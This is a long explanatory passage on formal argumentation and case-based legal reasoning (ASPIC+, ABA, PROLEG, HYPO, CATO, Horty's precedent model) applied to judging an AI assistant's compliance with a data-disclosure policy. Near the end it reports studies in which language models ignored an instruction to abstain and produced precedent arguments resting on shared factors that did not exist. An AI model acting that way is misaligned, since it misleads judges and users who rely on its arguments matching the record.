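Arguments A to D apply rules r₁ to r₄ respectively. A and B rebut each other because they reach opposite conclusions. We rank r₂ above r₁ because the policy uses the word "except", so B defeats A and A does not defeat B. C undercuts B and D undercuts C, and neither attack depends on a ranking. As in the hand-drawn graph, D defeats C, C defeats B, and B defeats A. The grounded extension again contains B and D, so the assistant complied.

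If the author of the rules forgets to rank r₂ above r₁, A and B defeat each other in the most common case, where the caller is verified and there is no fraud hold. Every routine call then ends up undecided.

The author could also write the verification exception as an undercutter, verified ⇒ ¬r₁, which needs no ranking. The choice matters once the policy contains another prohibition, such as a fifth rule against disclosing data from sealed accounts to anyone. If a court has sealed the account, the exception written as a rebuttal contradicts the fifth rule too, and somebody has to rank that rule above r₂. As an undercutter, the exception switches off only r₁, so the fifth rule still applies. An undercutter is therefore safer for an exception to one rule, while a rebuttal suits a permission meant to compete with several prohibitions.

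The customer's extra security questions support the premise "verified". They could help defend B if a second record undermined it by listing the identity check as failed, but they could not help against C, which undercuts r₂.

The disputed approval also becomes easier to handle. "Approved" and "¬approved" are premises that undermine each other. If the policy ranks the supervisor's own console above a copied record, the approval stands and the case has a verdict. Without such a ranking, the tie remains.

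A rule can also be a scheme with a separate instance for each person or item, and an undercutter can disable one instance without affecting the others. If r₃ is a scheme over items of data, the approval that covers only the account balance undercuts r₃(balance) but not r₃(transactions). The hold still applies to the transactions that the assistant read out, so the verdict is correctly a violation.

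### Last link and weakest link

Policy authors usually rank individual rules, not whole arguments, so ASPIC+ needs a principle for deriving a ranking of arguments from a ranking of rules. The last-link principle compares the last defeasible rules that each argument uses, and compares their premises only if neither argument uses defeasible rules. The weakest-link principle compares all the defeasible rules and all the ordinary premises. For both principles, Modgil and Prakken use a comparison in which one set of rules ranks below another if some rule in the first ranks below every rule in the second.

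Suppose a verified customer asks for a balance while a third person's voice is audible on the line. The policy contains these rules, in the order of priority d₁ < d₃ < d₂:

d₁: third voice ⇒ someone is coaching the caller

d₂: someone is coaching the caller ⇒ do not disclose

d₃: verified customer asks ⇒ disclose

Both facts, the voice and the verification, are assumed to be certain. The last-link principle compares d₂ with d₃, and since d₂ ranks higher, the assistant must not disclose the balance. The weakest-link principle also considers d₁, which ranks below d₃, so the argument against disclosure loses and the assistant should read out the balance.

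Modgil and Prakken discuss a library case with the same structure. A professor snores in the library, and snoring counts as misbehaviour. The library may deny access to people who misbehave, but not to professors. They report the view that the last-link principle suits legal rules like these, because the real conflict is between the two rules about access. When they replace the rules with generalisations about who likes whisky, the weakest-link principle seems better, because doubt about an early step should weaken everything that follows.

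Compliance arguments often mix claims about facts with rules of policy. In the example, d₁ is a guess about what is happening on the call, and d₂ is a rule of policy. Last link gives the argument the full rank of the prohibition, however weak the guess, so a debater could invoke the highest rule in the policy on feeble evidence. Weakest link takes doubt about the evidence into account, but it also compares a rule about evidence with a rule about conduct as if they belonged on one scale. It seems better to settle the facts first with weakest link, and then use last link to compare the policy rules that apply.

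Weakest link can also leave two arguments tied when both rely on the same low-ranked rule, even if the rest of one argument's rules rank higher than the other's. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) describes a version that ignores the shared rules and compares only the others.

Oddly, last link ranks a bare premise above every argument that uses a defeasible rule. In the fraud-hold rules, this protects the premise "verified" from any such argument, however convincing. A careful author would instead enter "the log lists the check as passed" as the premise and infer "verified" from it by a defeasible rule. An opponent could then rebut or undercut that inference.

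With either principle, the program must compare arguments at the point where they conflict. Suppose the recording shows that the third voice came from a radio, and a rule d₄ lets the program conclude from this that nobody was coaching the caller. Suppose also that d₄ ranks above d₁ but below d₂. The radio argument contradicts the step that used d₁ and defeats it. A program that compared whole arguments by last link would also compare d₄ with d₂, and find that the attack on the complete argument fails. It would reject the claim that someone was coaching the caller but still accept the conclusion drawn from that claim. Modgil and Prakken use failures of this type to argue against applying preferences to an abstract graph. The same objection applies to a hybrid system that extracts complete arguments from a debate, gives each a strength and deletes the attacks from weaker arguments on stronger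 ones.

### When accepted conclusions clash

In 2007, Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud proposed conditions, known as rationality postulates, that any set of accepted arguments should meet. In the form that Modgil and Prakken use, there are four:

- Sub-argument closure: if the set contains an argument, it contains all its sub-arguments.
- Strict closure: if strict rules lead from the accepted conclusions to a further statement, that statement is also an accepted conclusion.
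- Direct consistency: no two accepted conclusions contradict each other.
- Indirect consistency: no contradiction follows from the accepted conclusions by strict rules.

The radio case violated the first of these. Consistency can fail even when each rule looks sensible. Suppose a document policy has two defeasible rules, "published on the website ⇒ public" and "marked internal ⇒ confidential", and ranks the second higher. It also has a strict rule, public → ¬confidential. A document marked internal has been published on the website.

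One argument concludes that the document is public and therefore not confidential, and the other concludes that it is confidential. The first rebuts the second, but the attack fails because the "marked internal" rule has priority under last link. The second cannot rebut the first, because the first reaches "¬confidential" by a strict rule. Nothing defeats either argument, so every semantics accepts both, and the framework concludes that the document is both confidential and not confidential. An AI assistant could use one conclusion to justify sharing the document, and an auditor could use the other to find a violation. This contradiction can occur even if the solver gives the same output every time.

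Adding the strict rule's transposition, confidential → ¬public, solves this problem. The second argument can now continue to "¬public", which rebuts the claim that the document is public. The rebuttal succeeds as a defeat because "marked internal" ranks higher, so only "confidential" and "¬public" survive. Modgil and Prakken report more generally that all four postulates hold if the axioms are consistent, the strict rules include their transpositions (or meet a similar condition), and the preference ordering is reasonable in a technical sense that both last link and weakest link satisfy. A program can check the first two conditions on many rule sets before anyone brings a case.

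If arguments can attack conclusions drawn by strict rules and the two document rules have equal rank, one preferred extension accepts both "public" and "confidential" but leaves out the consequences that would make the contradiction explicit. That extension is directly consistent, but it violates strict closure and indirect consistency.

A contradiction in one case can also affect unrelated cases. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so if the strict rules include all of classical logic, an argument for "approved" and an argument for "¬approved" can combine into an argument for any statement, including one that attacks the verdict on another customer's call. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (Cramer and Friese, 2026) therefore adds two postulates, non-interference and crash resistance, which keep unrelated bodies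 of knowledge from affecting each other. Cramer and Friese present what they believe is the first ASPIC-style framework to meet all five of their postulates under a version of preferred semantics, with preferences and undercutting, while also letting arguments rebut strict conclusions. They also found that an earlier framework's proof had overlooked strict rules without any conditions. For most policies, it is safer to use few strict rules and keep them to definitions.

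### Other ways to write the rules

Assumption-based argumentation (ABA) gets by with a single kind of attack. All its rules are strict, and the doubt is in explicit assumptions, each of which has a contrary. An argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of one of its assumptions. In ABA, the running example looks like this:

violation ← disclosed, no exception applies

an exception applies ← verified, the exception is in force

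the exception is suspended ← hold, the hold is in force

the hold is lifted ← approved

In ABA, "no exception applies", "the exception is in force" and "the hold is in force" are assumptions, and the contrary of each is the head of the next rule down. This produces the same chain of four arguments without any priorities. ABA also provides a list of every assumption the verdict depends on, which an auditor can check one by one. Where a policy does need priorities, *ABA+* (2016) adds preferences between assumptions. All its attacks become undermining attacks when it is translated into ASPIC+.

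Defeasible logic programming (DeLP), developed by Alejandro García and Guillermo Simari, can resolve many conflicts between rules without an explicit ranking. By default, it prefers the argument that uses more specific information. "Disclosed to a verified customer ⇒ ¬violation" beats "disclosed ⇒ violation" because it also takes into account who received the information. Specificity does not help when two rules concern different matters, such as privacy and a police request, since neither is a special case of the other. To answer a question, the program builds an argument, then the counterarguments strong enough to defeat it, then the counterarguments to those, and so on in a tree. An argument fails if any counterargument to it in the tree survives, so each side must answer every serious reply, as in a debate.

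So far, the only outcomes have been violation and no violation. Defeasible deontic logic distinguishes what someone must do [O], must not do [F] and may do [P]. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, use it for an Australian telecommunications code, under which a supplier must not close a complaint unless, for example, the consumer agrees:

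complaint(X) ⇒ [O] ¬closeComplaint(X)

complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)

Consent permits the supplier to close the complaint but does not require it. If the second rule had [O] instead of [P], a supplier that kept working on the complaint would be breaking the code.

A superiority relation settles conflicts between rules. To prove a conclusion, one needs a rule for it whose conditions hold. For every rule supporting the opposite, one must also show that its conditions fail or find an applicable rule that ranks above it. An exception to an exception is usually another rule about the same action, so its conditions must be written carefully. Suppose a policy writer adds "hold, approved ⇒ [P] disclose" and ranks it above the fraud hold, but omits verification. If an unverified caller has an approval, the general prohibition and the new permission both apply and neither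 outranks the other, so one can prove neither that disclosure is forbidden nor that it is permitted. Adding "verified" to the new rule's conditions restores the prohibition.

The logic also covers compensatory obligations, which are duties that arise when someone breaches another duty. For example, if the assistant discloses data when it should not, the policy might require it to notify the customer within a day. An assistant that gives this notice has still broken the original rule but has met the compensatory obligation, and a single label of "violation" would not show the difference between it and an assistant that gave no notice.

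Evidence can also be missing or contradictory. *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and Ji, 2026) presents MONIR, a rule language that records the support for and against each fact separately, so a fact can have support on one side, both or neither. A rule can exempt a case from another named rule. When the records of the supervisor's approval conflict, the approval still cancels the hold, but the system attaches a warning that the cancellation rests on contradictory evidence. A separate reporting policy then determines the verdict, so the organisation must choose explicitly how to treat such cases. Evaluation takes polynomial time when the evidence is fixed, but working out what would follow if missing evidence turned up can be NP-hard or coNP-hard.

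### From the British Nationality Act to PROLEG

The legal history of these methods starts with a program that had no explicit arguments. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated most of the 1981 Act into rules for the programming language Prolog. Sadri, then a student, wrote the rules, about 500 in all, in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. They covered about 50 of the Act's 73 pages. *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming Workshop at the ICLP 94 Conference* (Tiscornia, 1995) lists the work among the first and best-known projects of its kind, which others followed, mostly in Europe.

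The program handled exceptions by negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails. Section 11(1) of the Act made certain people citizens "subject to" subsection (2). The corresponding rule granted citizenship if the main conditions held and the program could not prove that subsection (2) prevented it. Negation as failure is reasonable when the program has all the relevant information. In the fraud-hold case, it would treat an approval missing from the log as one that was never given, which can be wrong if the log is incomplete.

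Under another provision, a newborn infant found abandoned in the United Kingdom was a citizen "unless the contrary is shown". Sergot and colleagues found that a simple translation reversed what the drafters intended. If nobody knew who the parents were, the program failed to show that either parent qualified, so it inferred that neither did and refused citizenship. The rule needed one kind of negation for failing to show something and another for showing that it is false.

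In the mid-1990s, Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor built a system with both kinds of negation, in which conflicting rules produce competing arguments. A proof takes the form of a dialogue, and an argument is justified if its proponent can leave the opponent without a move, whatever the opponent tries. The parties can also argue about which rules take priority. Suppose a company's new regional policy permits a disclosure that its older global policy forbids. One side argues that newer rules take precedence, the other argues that global rules outrank regional ones, and either may then argue about which principle is stronger. *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* similarly extends Dung's framework by adding arguments for preferring some arguments to others.

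Ken Satoh, one of the two leaders of the NeSyDebates project, took another route with PROLEG in 2010. PROLEG is a Prolog-based language that implements a theory of how Japanese judges decide civil cases when some facts remain unproven. *KRAG Framework for Enhancing LLMs in the Legal Domain* (2024) explains that it separates the facts that normally establish a legal conclusion from the exceptional facts that can overturn it, using a special "exception" predicate. The running example would have one general rule and three exceptions:

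violation ⇐ disclosed

exception(violation, verified caller)

exception(verified caller, fraud hold)

exception(fraud hold, supervisor's approval)

Stating rules and exceptions separately is close to the way policies are written, and it needs no numerical priorities because each exception is linked to what it overrides. The separation also helps determine which party has to prove which facts. *Beyond Logic Programming for Legal Reasoning* (2023) translates a PROLEG program into a different formalism and outlines a version that allows exceptions to exceptions.

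### Words that resist definition

The most common objection to this approach is that policies depend on words such as "harmful", "reasonable" and "sensitive", which nobody can define in advance. Legal theorists call such words open-textured because their meaning is clear in familiar cases but uncertain in new ones. Writing a rule against harmful advice is easy, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular piece of advice is harmful.

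Sergot and colleagues had the same problem with "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". They left these phrases as unanalysed conditions, so the program could output that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. They also found that vague phrases occurred only at the lowest level of detail in the Act, while the higher levels depended mostly on concrete matters such as dates and places of birth. The program could therefore do a lot of the reasoning before anyone had to make a judgement.

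COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022), an assessment from a research project on computational law, objects that the logic program leaves users to interpret vague terms, although only courts and tribunals can settle their meaning with authority. In an AI judge, a language model does this interpretation instead. It may interpret "harmful" differently from the policy's owner, and the formal derivation that follows can make the result look more certain than it is.

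Defeasible rules partly solve the problem of open-textured terms such as "harmful", because they can support the conclusion that something is harmful without defining the term. One rule might create a presumption that instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful, and another might do the same for advice to exceed a drug's maximum dose. An undercutter could disable the second rule when a doctor has prescribed the higher dose. Sergot and colleagues suggested drawing such rules of thumb from earlier cases, and much later work in AI and law bases arguments directly on precedents.

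The objection is weaker for the fraud-hold policy, which contains hardly any open terms, than for a policy that simply forbids harmful content. Many AI policies contain both kinds of clause, so it makes sense to formalise their exceptions and precedence rules first and leave the open terms as separate questions.

### Choosing the priorities

Rankings decide many conflicts, and Modgil and Prakken's framework lets users choose any ranking. A critic can fairly object that users make the real value judgement before the program runs. If a user ranks privacy above customer service, the solver will resolve conflicts between them in favour of privacy, but it can't determine whether that ranking was right.

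Policies already contain priorities, such as the four tiers of rules in the Claude Code documentation, and writing the ranking down at least makes it visible. About 500 rules, as in the Nationality Act program, make nearly 125,000 pairs, but an author needs to rank only the pairs that can conflict, which are far fewer. Specificity settles some of those conflicts, and undercutters need no ranking.

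Some gaps in a ranking are also harmless. If there was a fraud hold and no approval, the verdict is "violation" whichever of r₁ and r₂ ranks higher, because the hold disables r₂. If there was also an approval, the verdict depends on their order. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) studies frameworks in which the preferences are only partly specified. A practical system could run each case under every ranking the policy allows, and ask the policy's owner to choose only when the verdicts differ.

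*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) instead derives the preferences from the people affected. It uses ASPIC+ for decisions such as whether a home assistant should disclose sensitive information. Each person's values determine which reasons count as relevant, and the framework compares individuals' reasons without adding them up, so five mild objections do not outweigh one serious one. This gives the ranking a moral basis, but someone still has to estimate how much each person cares about each value.

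Prakken and Sartor let the parties argue about priorities, which suits a court because a judge has the authority to settle the matter. This is riskier in a debate between two models, because a debater who can't win under the policy's ranking has an incentive to argue for a different one. The policy's ranking should stay fixed during the debate, and debaters should be able to argue about priority only where the policy leaves it open.

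### Exceptions nobody foresaw

Even a careful author will miss some exceptions. The Nationality Act made abandoned infants citizens when their parents were unknown. Sergot and colleagues pointed out that if the parents later turned up and neither had a status that qualified the child for citizenship, the conclusion that the child was a citizen would have to be withdrawn. The Act had no provision for this, and the drafters seem not to have considered it.

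Defenders of defeasible rules reply that these rules were designed to be revised. A new undercutter can block an old rule in some cases without changing the old rule's text. In the running example, if the company decides that a court order should also lift a fraud hold, it can add "court order ⇒ ¬r₃" and leave the other rules unchanged.

Other revisions require changes to many rules. Sergot and colleagues first wrote "x is a parent of y" as a permanent fact. But under a later section of the Act, illegitimate children could become legitimate when their parents married, and the Act treated a man as the father only of his legitimate children. Parenthood therefore depended on the date, and they had to change every rule that mentioned parenthood. They wrote that once the program had hundreds of rules, whether a change was easy was "largely a matter of luck". Writing the rules is also slow. Horner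 and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence from large projects that an experienced coder can formalise only four or five pages a day, which is one reason for interest in having language models write the rules.

It is harder to decide what to do when the rules give a bad verdict in an unforeseen case. Suppose a verified customer with a held account is having a medical emergency abroad and needs to know whether a payment to a hospital went through. No supervisor is available, and the policy has no emergency exception. The solver will report a violation if the assistant answers. An LLM judge reading the policy as prose might excuse the disclosure, which many people would think right, but the same flexibility would let a skilful debater persuade it to make exceptions the company never intended.

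A hybrid system can report both the verdict under the policy as written and the verdict if the proposed exception were added. The policy's owner can then adopt the exception, which will also apply to later cases. When an assistant has to act before it can ask anyone, the policy needs a general emergency clause, but "emergency" is itself open-textured.

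## Precedents, factors and values

Courts settle the meaning of a word like "emergency" one case at a time, and lawyers argue about how closely a new dispute resembles the old ones. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (Santosh, Ashley and colleagues, 2024) credits Anne Gardner with the usual description of this move from rules to cases, which is that it happens "when the rules run out". A company that adds an emergency clause to its fraud-hold policy could use its past compliance decisions in the same way.

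Cases that are alike in law can look very different. In *HYPO's Legacy*, Bench-Capon describes a line of decisions that treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car, because each was dangerous but didn't look dangerous. Researchers in AI and law therefore compare cases by features that matter legally, and most of their work builds on a program called HYPO.

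### HYPO and the three-ply argument

Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented HYPO in 1987. It covers American trade secrets law, under which a plaintiff has to show that its information was valuable, that it made reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and that the defendant obtained or used it improperly.

HYPO compares cases along 13 dimensions. A dimension is typically a scale, with one end favouring the plaintiff and the other favouring the defendant. For example, one dimension counts the outsiders to whom the plaintiff disclosed the secret, and another ranks the plaintiff's security measures on an eight-point scale. Some dimensions have only one or two values, such as whether the defendant paid an employee to change employers.

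From these comparisons, HYPO builds an argument in three steps, or plies:

1. The plaintiff cites a past case that a plaintiff won and that is as close as possible to the new one.
2. The defendant distinguishes that case by pointing to differences that make the new plaintiff's position weaker. The defendant also cites counterexamples, which are cases at least as close that defendants won.
3. The plaintiff distinguishes the counterexamples, points out where its own position is stronger than in the precedents, and tries to show that its weaknesses are not fatal. It can do this by citing a plaintiff who had the same weakness and still won.

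One precedent counts as closer than another only if it shares with the new case every dimension that the other shares, and at least one more. When *USM Corp v Marson Fastener Corp* is the new case, the plaintiff can cite *Space Aero v Darling*. The defendant can reply that USM, unlike the plaintiff in *Space Aero*, disclosed its secrets to outsiders, and can cite two other cases that defendants won. *Space Aero* shares three dimensions with the new case. One of the defendant's counterexamples shares only two, but those two are not among the three, so neither precedent is closer.

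Every ply, or turn in the argument, has to name a real case or a specific difference between cases, and a program can check this. Ordinary debates between language models have no such requirement.

### CATO and issue-based prediction

Vincent Aleven and Ashley built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. It replaces dimensions with 26 factors. A factor is a typical pattern of facts, such as "the plaintiff adopted security measures", that is either present or absent and always favours the same side. This makes it easy to find the differences that a defendant can use against a precedent that a plaintiff won: the pro-plaintiff factors that only the precedent has and the pro-defendant factors that only the new case has. All other differences strengthen the new plaintiff's position.

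CATO also arranges the factors in a hierarchy, in which they count for or against more abstract factors, and these bear on legal issues. The hierarchy shows how to downplay a distinction. Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Towards Formalising Argumentation about Legal Cases*, work through *Mason v Jack Daniels Distillery*, where the plaintiff cites *Bryce v Gladstone*, which the plaintiff won. The defendant has three distinctions:

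- Competitors could reverse-engineer Mason's information. The plaintiff replies that Mason's product was unique. Both factors bear on the same abstract factor, so one can cancel the other.
- Bryce had a nondisclosure agreement. The plaintiff replies that Mason took security measures, which can substitute for the agreement as evidence of an effort to keep the secret.
- The products in *Bryce* were identical. Nothing in *Mason* substitutes for this, so the defendant can emphasise it.

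Wyner and colleagues write these moves as defeasible rules for ASPIC+. A distinction undercuts the argument from precedent, and downplaying undercuts the distinction.

CATO does not predict who will win. Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley added prediction in a program called issue-based prediction (IBP). IBP sorts the factors under five issues, works out which side the factors and past cases favour on each issue that the case raises, and combines the answers with a rule taken from a standard legal text:

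misappropriation ← valuable, kept secret, and (improper means, or use in breach of confidence)

IBP ignores an issue if the only factors that bear on it are weak, meaning that they hardly change a side's chance of winning. Bench-Capon reports that in a test on about 185 cases, IBP predicted 91% correctly and abstained once. A version of HYPO predicted only 68% correctly, mainly because it abstained 50 times, but it was right in 93% of the cases it answered. HYPO's record might be preferable for a compliance judge that can pass hard cases to a person.

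Sorting factors by issue would also suit policies, because anyone comparing two emergencies could then ignore facts that bear on other clauses.

### When a past decision binds

HYPO and CATO produce arguments for both sides, but they don't determine when a precedent leaves a judge no choice. The philosopher John Horty gave a formal answer based on a fortiori reasoning: if a past case went one way, a new case that is at least as strong for the same side must go that way too. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) states the condition with sets. Let X be the factors of a past case with outcome o, and N the factors of the new case. X forces outcome o in N if

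pro(X) ⊆ pro(N) and con(N) ⊆ con(X)

where "pro" picks out the factors that favour o and "con" the factors that oppose it. In words, the new case has everything that helped the winner before, and nothing counts against the winner that did not count before.

Suppose the company now lets its assistant disclose data from a held account "in an emergency", and its reviewers have ruled on three calls. They have yet to decide a fourth, from a verified customer who needs to know whether a payment to a hospital went through.

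| Call | Factors for permitting disclosure | Factors for a violation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | health at risk, no supervisor available | unfamiliar number | permitted |
| Rent | no supervisor available, deadline | unfamiliar number, failed identity check earlier that day | violation |
| Clinic | health at risk | failed identity check earlier that day, new password | violation |
| Hospital | health at risk, no supervisor available, deadline | unfamiliar number | ? |

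The Hospital call has both factors that favoured disclosure in Pharmacy, plus a deadline, and its only factor against disclosure was also present in Pharmacy. The reviewers must therefore permit the disclosure. Rent and Clinic do not bind them, because the callers in those cases had failed an identity check.

Suppose the Hospital caller had also failed a check earlier that day. Pharmacy no longer binds, because the reviewers in that case did not have to weigh a failed check. Rent does not bind because nobody's health was at risk, and Clinic does not bind because the caller's password had just changed. The Hospital reviewers are therefore free to decide either way.

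This freedom covers most combinations of factors. With three factors on each side, there are 49 combinations with at least one factor on both sides, and the three past decisions settle 10 of them. If the reviewers permit the disclosure in the harder Hospital call, they settle two more, including that call. If they find a violation, they settle seven more, because every case with fewer reasons for disclosure and at least the same reasons against it must then also be a violation.

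A precedent can bind more widely if its reasons are recorded. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out Horty's "reason model", in which the judge names a subset of the factors favouring the winning side as sufficient for the decision. If the Pharmacy reviewers had written that the health risk alone outweighed the unfamiliar number, later reviewers would have to permit disclosure in such a case even when a supervisor was available. An AI judge that returns a verdict without reasons can create only the narrower kind of precedent.

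Precedents can also supply priorities between rules, which someone writing a policy in ASPIC+ would otherwise have to choose. Prakken and Sartor showed in 1998 how to turn a precedent into one rule for each side and a priority for the winner's rule. But precedents can't supply every priority. Bench-Capon notes that 26 factors, split evenly between the two sides, give each side more than 8,000 sets of factors, with over 67 million possible comparisons between one side's sets and the other's.

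Past decisions can also contradict each other. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give an example with two trade secret cases. In the first, the plaintiff won although its product could be reverse-engineered and it had disclosed the secret. The only factor in its favour was that it had taken security measures. In the second, the plaintiff had taken security measures and been deceived by the defendant, but it lost, although the only factor against it was that its product could be reverse-engineered. If a new case had all four factors, the first decision would require the plaintiff to win and the second would require it to lose. Di Florio and colleagues resolve such conflicts with the common-law principle that the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. A company could similarly rank an appeals panel above its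 first-line reviewers.

The a fortiori test takes the factors as given, so an advocate who cannot distinguish a precedent will dispute whether the factors apply, for example whether a migraine puts someone's health at risk. CATO's factor "reverse-engineerable" raises the same problem, since a competitor can probably reverse-engineer anything with enough effort. HYPO's dimensions can record how serious a risk was, but someone still has to decide how serious the risk from a migraine is.

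### Values and audiences

Precedents alone cannot settle the harder Hospital call, so reviewers need some other reason to decide it. Donald Berman and Carole Hafner proposed in 1993 that researchers link each factor to the purposes of the law it affects. Later researchers mostly call these purposes values. Trevor Bench-Capon added values to Dung's model in 2003 with value-based argumentation frameworks. Each argument promotes a value, and each audience, meaning the people an argument is addressed to, ranks the values. An argument a defeats an argument b for an audience if

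a attacks b, and the audience does not rank b's value above a's value

Two arguments attack each other in the harder Hospital call. One, which promotes customer welfare, is that the assistant was right to answer because the customer's health was at risk. The other, which promotes account security, is that the assistant should have refused because the failed check and the unfamiliar number suggested fraud.

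If the audience ranks welfare first, the attack from security fails. The grounded extension then contains only the argument for answering, so the disclosure was permitted. If the audience ranks security first, the grounded extension contains only the argument for refusing, so the disclosure was a violation.

Some disputes have the same outcome under both rankings. If the recording shows that the caller invented the hospital visit, this gives a third argument, which attacks the argument from health. Bench-Capon's approach treats truth as a value that every reasonable audience ranks first, so the attack succeeds for both audiences. The verdict is then a violation, and a debater can't avoid it by choosing a convenient ranking.

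In this framework, one set of facts can produce two verdicts, which seems correct as a description of disagreement. Two reviewers who accept every fact about the call may still disagree about how much risk of fraud to accept for the sake of a customer's health, and the framework shows exactly what they disagree about. Differences in values can also explain why courts in different times and places have decided similar cases differently.

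For adjudication, however, there is normally one policy with one owner, and an assistant needs to know in advance which verdict to expect. Leaving the ranking of values open is then a defect, which the owner can correct by setting that ranking in the policy, as with the ranking of rules.

Bench-Capon and Sartor instead derived rankings from precedents. Their method identifies which sets of factors won in past cases, translates those sets into values, and uses the resulting preferences to decide new cases. This can be difficult because no single ranking of welfare and security can reproduce the decisions in two of the three past calls, Pharmacy and Clinic. Someone's health was at risk in both, but welfare prevailed in Pharmacy and security prevailed in Clinic.

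The reviewers probably thought that a failed check and a new password were stronger evidence of fraud than an unfamiliar number, though they may have been inconsistent. Bench-Capon acknowledges that some conflicts require balancing values rather than ranking them, as when courts weigh urgency against privacy in deciding whether police may search a car without a warrant. A strict ranking suits a policy whose owner wants one value to win every time, which probably isn't the case for most emergency clauses.

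### Extracting factors with language models

Experts had to read every case and mark its factors by hand, which limited these systems to a few hundred cases. In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this work on demand. Their system, AAM-CBR, builds on a method that Satoh and Toni, the leaders of NeSyDebates, developed with Kristijonas Čyras in 2016.

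In the 2016 method, each past case is an argument for its outcome, and a default case with no factors is an argument for the default outcome. Case A attacks case B if they have opposite outcomes and A has all of B's factors and at least one more, unless a third case with A's outcome has all of B's factors plus some, but not all, of A's additional ones. The new case attacks every past case that has a factor the new case lacks, which removes that past case as irrelevant. The verdict is the default outcome if the default case is in the grounded extension, and the opposite outcome otherwise.

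In one example, a bank approves credit card applications by default. It once rejected an applicant with a limited credit history, and once approved an applicant with a limited history and insufficient income but long, stable employment. A new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. The past approval is irrelevant because the new applicant lacks two of its factors, so the past rejection stands and defeats the default. The bank therefore rejects the application.

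AAM-CBR assigns a language model agent to the text of each past case. The agent judges whether the new case's factors cover everything relevant in that text. If it answers yes, it lists which of those factors the text contains, and a symbolic program then computes the verdict. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested this on 50 sets of synthetic credit card applications, each with ten past cases and five new ones, and compared it with putting all the cases into a single prompt. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the 2016 method's. GPT-4o's accuracy was as follows, with results before the slash when the default was rejection and after it when the default was approval.

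| Factors in the new case | Single prompt | Single prompt with the method explained | AAM-CBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54% / 60% | 64% / 54% | 24% / 46% |
| 8 | 46% / 62% | 52% / 48% | 74% / 66% |
| 10 | 18% / 80% | 28% / 44% | 98% / 96% |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that symbolic reasoning matters more as the number of factors grows. That may be true, but the test had only ten factors in total. When a new case has all ten, every past case is relevant, so an agent that always judges past cases relevant is always right. With six factors, only about one past case in sixteen is relevant, and the agents judged too many of them relevant. About half of the six-factor cases would have had no relevant precedent, so a program that always returned the default would probably have beaten AAM-CBR there. The symbolic part worked as designed, but the verdicts were wrong when the language model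 accepted precedents that did not apply.

Models' internal activations contain information about factors. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of three small open models as they processed short synthetic passages. The classifiers detected all 26 CATO factors almost perfectly. But a classifier that used only words and word pairs did nearly as well, so the result does not show whether the models recognise a factor independently of its typical wording. This matters in a real dispute because each side will choose its wording with care.

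### Arguing from precedent with language models

Comparing cases is also hard for models when someone else has supplied the factors. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, gave six models pairs of cases with four CATO factors each, and a symbolic solver worked out the right answers. There were 253 problems for each of three tasks:

- List the distinctions between the cases. All six models scored 100%.
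- Use the factor hierarchy to say whether a given distinction can be emphasised and whether it can be downplayed. The five reasoning models scored from 65% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 92% (GPT-5). A version of Qwen3 without extended reasoning scored 30%.
- List all the significant distinctions, meaning those that one side can emphasise and the other cannot downplay. The reasoning models scored from 11% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 34% (Qwen3), and Qwen3 without extended reasoning scored zero.

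An answer to the last task counted only if the whole list was correct, so a model could get most of the distinctions right and still score zero. On the second task, GPT-5 reasoned for longer when it was wrong (4,456 tokens on average) than when it was right (3,081), perhaps because harder problems take longer. These models date from 2025, and current ones may do much better. But given the factors and the hierarchy, a short program solves all three tasks exactly, so there is little reason to give that part of the work to a language model.

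Models also make baseless arguments from precedent. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to write three-ply arguments about a new case and two precedents. They ran three tests, each with 30 sets of cases. Another model, GPT-4.1, extracted the factors that each argument cited, and a program compared them with the actual factors in the cases.

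When the cases did share factors, the models rarely invented any, and every model scored above 90% accuracy on this measure in both tests of this kind. However, they omitted many factors that were present. In the standard test, GPT-4o mentioned 85% of the available factors and GPT-4o-mini only 42%. In a debate, such an omission can leave the judge unaware of a distinction that should have decided the case.

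In the remaining test, the new case shared no factors with either precedent. The prompt told the models to stop if they found no shared factors, but most argued anyway.

| Model | Share of cases in which it abstained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% |
| Qwen-QwQ-32B | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 23% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4o-mini | 0% |

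In one case, the DeepSeek model's reasoning included the instruction to stop, but the model then produced an argument based on common factors that did not exist. More often, the baseless arguments cited factors that were in the cases. A judge who checked each cited fact against the record would have found few errors, even though the precedent did not support the conclusion.

A later reflective multi-agent method is meant to improve abstention by having models check drafts. But when the factors are already symbolic, a program can test whether two cases share any before letting a debater cite one as a precedent for the other.

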